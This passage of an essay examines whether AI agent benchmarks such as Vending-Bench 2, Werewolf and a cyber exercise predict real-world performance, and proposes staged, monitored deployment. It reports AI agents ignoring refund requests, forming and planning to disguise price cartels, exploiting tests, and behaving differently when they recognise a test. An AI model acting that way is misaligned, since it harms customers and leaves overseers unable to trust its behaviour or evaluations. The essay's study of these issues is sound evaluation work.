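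A proper test of Kelly's claim would put several dozen models through both Werewolf and the same real office tasks, then check whether Werewolf scores improve predictions of performance on those tasks. It should also score the two roles separately. Villager scores might predict how well an assistant notices conflicting accounts. But a model has to deceive to succeed as a werewolf, so one that refuses to lie would get a low score for a quality most employers want.

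Kelly's other use for Werewolf, safety research, requires less evidence. If a model deceives other players skilfully, that shows it is capable of deception, even if its score doesn't correlate with its behaviour outside the game. It doesn't show whether the model would deceive anyone at work, because deception is within the rules of the game.

### Vending-Bench and the real shop

Vending-Bench has a real counterpart. After the first version was released, Andon Labs and Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, as Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes. The shop, a refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment, lost money. Anthropic reports that employees goaded the model, nicknamed Claudius, into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. At one point it also claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

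In a second phase later in 2025, Anthropic used a newer model and gave Claudius an AI boss, Seymour Cash, to set goals and approve strategies. In the latest reported result, The Decoder says the shop is profitable and weeks of negative margins are mostly in the past, but that the experiment exposed deep flaws in the agents' autonomy.

The simulated business has become far more profitable since then. Gemini 4 Carbon came first in the November 2026 results with $16,484, according to a Chinese report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* says Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. That figure is calculated, and the estimate doesn't show that anyone has achieved it in the simulation.

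| | Vending-Bench 2 | Anthropic's shop |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | A program calculates sales from price, season, weather and day of the week | Office staff who can haggle, joke and make odd requests |
| Main source of trickery | Suppliers | Customers |
| Help | None | People handle physical work; later, an AI boss |
| Amount of evidence | Five or six simulated years per model | One shop, first for about a month, then a second phase |
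| Latest result | $16,484 for the best model (November 2026) | Profitable (second phase, 2025) |

The simulation correctly predicted one broad weakness. It tests whether an agent stays coherent over a long time, and agents in real shops have had trouble doing so. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, with an AI manager called Luna. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna forgot to schedule anyone for opening day. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it had forgotten the lateness policy it wrote, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026).

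Profits in the simulation and in the office shop both improved with newer models, which is consistent with the simulation being a useful guide to real performance. But Anthropic also changed how the shop was managed, so the shop's improvement may have come from either change.

Andon Labs added unreliable suppliers, late deliveries and demands for refunds to Vending-Bench 2 after encountering such problems with its real machines. These additions make the simulation more realistic, but they don't count as successful predictions.

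The biggest omission in Vending-Bench 2 is customers who talk the agent into bad deals. Claudius gave in to Anthropic's employees, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls that *Wall Street Journal* reporters persuaded another AI-run machine to give away its entire stock. Customers in Vending-Bench 2 buy according to a formula and write mainly to ask for refunds. This difference helps explain why Claudius was too generous to its customers while Opus 5 hardly paid any refunds in the simulation, though the models are more than a year apart, which may also have contributed.

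Profit also depends on conditions outside the simulation. The simulation charges $2 a day for a machine's location, while Andon Market's rent is $7,500 a month, or about $250 a day, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). A Ukrainian report, bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, puts the shop's early loss at about $13,000, and Slashdot relayed in September that it was still losing money fast. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a good first two weeks for an AI-run café in Stockholm. Neither business is enough like a vending machine to confirm or refute the simulation's results.

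In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems come up with their own businesses and try to make a profit in the real world. In early December 2026, the 15 businesses shown had each lost between $18 and $503. Together they had made 12 sales, which is too few to show whether models that do well in the simulation also do better with real customers.

To test whether simulated profits predict real ones, an evaluator would need many models running comparable real shops. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports seven real vending machines. Even if a different model had run each machine, and real profits had correlated with simulated ones at 0.6, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.28 to 0.93. Companies also prefer to give real shops to models that did well in tests, and a correlation is harder to detect among similarly good models.

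### An exercise between game and field

A large training exercise falls between a simulation and real use, since the people and equipment are real but the threat is staged. In *Accelerating AI Development with Cyber Arenas*, Cashman, Milner and colleagues (2025) tested an AI network sensor in Cyber Yankee, a two-week exercise in which National Guard units from New England face a simulated cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The exercise had over 300 participants and about 1,500 virtual machines, with four defending teams of 25 to 30 members each and an attacking team made up mostly of Marine reservists.

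The sensor captures network traffic and converts it into compact tables that AI programs can analyse. It doesn't decide whether an attack is under way. It processed about 20 megabytes of traffic an hour without difficulty and compressed it by a factor of more than 3,000.

During the exercise, network faults limited how much traffic reached the sensor, which depends on network equipment to send it copies. A laboratory test could easily have missed this problem. One operator suggested applying the same analysis to the processes running inside a computer. The researchers also learned that the small files could make logging practical on slow satellite links.

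This is useful evidence about whether the sensor can run in a messy network and whether people are interested in it, but not about whether it helps anyone stop an attack. Cashman and colleagues report no detection rate and no comparison between teams with and without the sensor. Their claim that such exercises build trust rests on participants' comments. The network was also small enough for the sensor to run with an eighth of the memory recommended for a full company network, so its smooth performance is weak evidence of how it would handle heavier loads.

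A future exercise could give the sensor to two of the four teams at random and measure how soon each team notices the attackers. If the sensor made no difference, the two teams with it would still be the first two to notice one time in six, because there are six ways to choose two teams out of four. One exercise is therefore not enough to show that the sensor helps, but the same result three years in a row would happen by chance only one time in 216.

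### Why conduct may differ at work

#### Fictional stakes

No real customer gains from a refund or loses from a lie in a simulation. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collusion, a gap this large would still occur about one time in ten.

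Models can behave differently when the same choice is presented in a different way. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short scenarios about dangers such as military escalation. Of these, 490 are prisoner's dilemmas, in which each side gains by being selfish whatever the other does, but both do worse if both are selfish than if both cooperate. When two copies of a model were given the scenario as a story, both cooperated in 47% of cases. When they were given only the payoffs, the models made the selfish choice about 91% of the time.

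Just adding the payoff numbers to the stories also lowered the share of socially best outcomes, by an average of 10.6 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken (a game about who backs down first). The share fell by 15 to 30 points for some models, hardly changed for others, and rose for Grok 4.1 Fast. An abstract game therefore predicts poorly how a model will act in a realistic story. The story may also predict real decisions poorly, since it has no real stakes either.

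#### Rewards for conduct that work would punish

The instructions in Vending-Bench 2 state that only a model's bank balance counts. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six competitive games, and in one game reasoned that ignoring refund requests carried no clear penalty. A real shop that ignored them would lose customers and might face legal action. In the simulation, any complaint to management got an automatic reply that somebody might or might not act on it.

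The game's incentives don't fully explain Opus 5's conduct, because the instructions didn't tell it to cheat anyone, and GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds under the same incentives and still won. Some real employers also set narrow profit targets and ignore complaints, so bad conduct in the simulation is a reason to look for similar conduct in a supervised trial, though evaluators can't use it to predict how often that conduct will occur there.

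Agents have also sometimes raised their scores in ways the designers didn't intend. Such a score partly measures skill at exploiting the test, so it can't be trusted to predict success at the real task.

#### Recognition of the test

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better, worse or more oddly than it would in real use. Andon Labs reported all three in 2026.

- In May, Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models, but apparently because it feared penalties built into the simulation. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* contrasts this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave ethical reasons for refusing to collude.
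- In June, Fable 5 used the unreality of the simulation as an excuse for misconduct. It called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", and later in the same run considered how to disguise it.
- In November, Fable 5.2 recalled details of the benchmark's paper, including how the program calculates sales. According to 新智元, it took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It placed small orders, paid about 40% more for the same goods and came twelfth, with $9,628. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to this caution.

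The evidence in all three cases is quotations from the models' reasoning, which show that models sometimes recognise a test but not how often. To measure a rate, Cobben and colleagues had a language model read the written reasoning of ten models and look for signs that a model had recognised a test and changed its behaviour to pass. It found such signs in 0.34% of samples on average, and in no more than 2% of any model's samples.

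These findings are compatible. Cobben and colleagues used short scenarios that call for a single decision. A run of Vending-Bench 2 takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so a model has far more chances to notice something artificial. Cobben and colleagues also tested older models, and their measure misses any model that recognises a test without writing that down. The low rate they found is reassuring about their scenarios, but an evaluator can't assume it holds for a long game with a published description.

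An evaluator can check whether obvious signs of a test change a model's behaviour by running two versions of a scenario, one with those signs and one built from real correspondence with the names changed. If the model behaves differently, the version with the obvious signs is a poor basis for predictions. A model that treats every supplier's bankruptcy as a possible test could also cause trouble at work, because it may ignore a real bankruptcy.

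### From arena to monitored use

An arena score alone can't support a claim about real work, so a company should give a system real responsibility in stages. Before each stage, the designer writes down what results to expect if the arena score predicts real performance. Otherwise almost any result can look like confirmation afterwards. The figures below are for a fictitious system that finds the right service date in 80% of arena runs.

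| Stage | Set-up | Predictions written beforehand | Mismatch that sends the designer back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Unseen scenarios, no consequences for real people | Experienced HR staff do better than newcomers; the system finds 75–85% of dates; no breach of confidence in 200 runs | Newcomers do as well as experienced staff, or the system does well only on scenarios like those its developers used |
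| Supervised trial | 100 real cases; an HR manager approves every message and entry | 72–88 correct proposals; most errors come from misleading records; no breaches | A result outside the range, any attempted breach, or a common kind of error that the arena never produced |
| Monitored use | The system handles routine cases alone; staff check a random tenth and every complaint | About the same error rate as in the trial; no rise over time; no breaches | More errors without supervision, errors that increase over time, or any breach |

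The range of 72 to 88 is what chance alone would usually produce in 100 cases if the true rate were still 80%. This range assumes that the real cases are about as hard as those in the arena. If most real cases are easier, the designer should make separate predictions for those with conflicting records.

In the supervised trial, as in the arena, the company should record each proposal before the HR manager sees it, along with any hints she gives. If a manager had reminded Luna of its own lateness policy and counted the dismissal as a success, the result would have hidden the fact that Luna had forgotten the policy. People affected by a trial also need protection. SFist reports that Andon Labs formally employs the staff of Andon Market and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on Luna's judgement alone. The manager must also be able to stop the system, unlike the management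 in Vending-Bench.

A trial without a breach doesn't prove good conduct. After 100 cases with no breaches, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, which would mean 60 breaches a year in a company that handles 2,000 cases annually. The next stage therefore has to keep checking for breaches.

*Monitored use.* The system shouldn't be able to tell which cases staff will check, since it might take more care with those. If it breaches confidence in 1% of 2,000 cases, a random tenth has an 87% chance of including at least one breach. Staff should check more than a tenth at first, and the company should retest the system in the arena whenever it changes the model, its tools or its instructions.

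A surprisingly good result outside the arena is also a mismatch. If a system scores 80% in the arena but gets 97 of 100 real dates right, the arena may contain traps that rarely occur at work, and its rankings may reflect how well systems avoid those traps.

How the designer should change the arena depends on how its results differ from behaviour outside it. If a new kind of error appears outside, the designer should add a scenario for it, much as Andon Labs added unreliable suppliers after its experience with real machines. If a familiar error appears at a different rate, the arena's mix of easy and hard cases may be wrong. If only conduct differs, the designer should look at the stakes, the incentives and any signs that the model is being tested. A trial used to revise the arena can't also confirm the revision, so the next predictions have to be about new cases.
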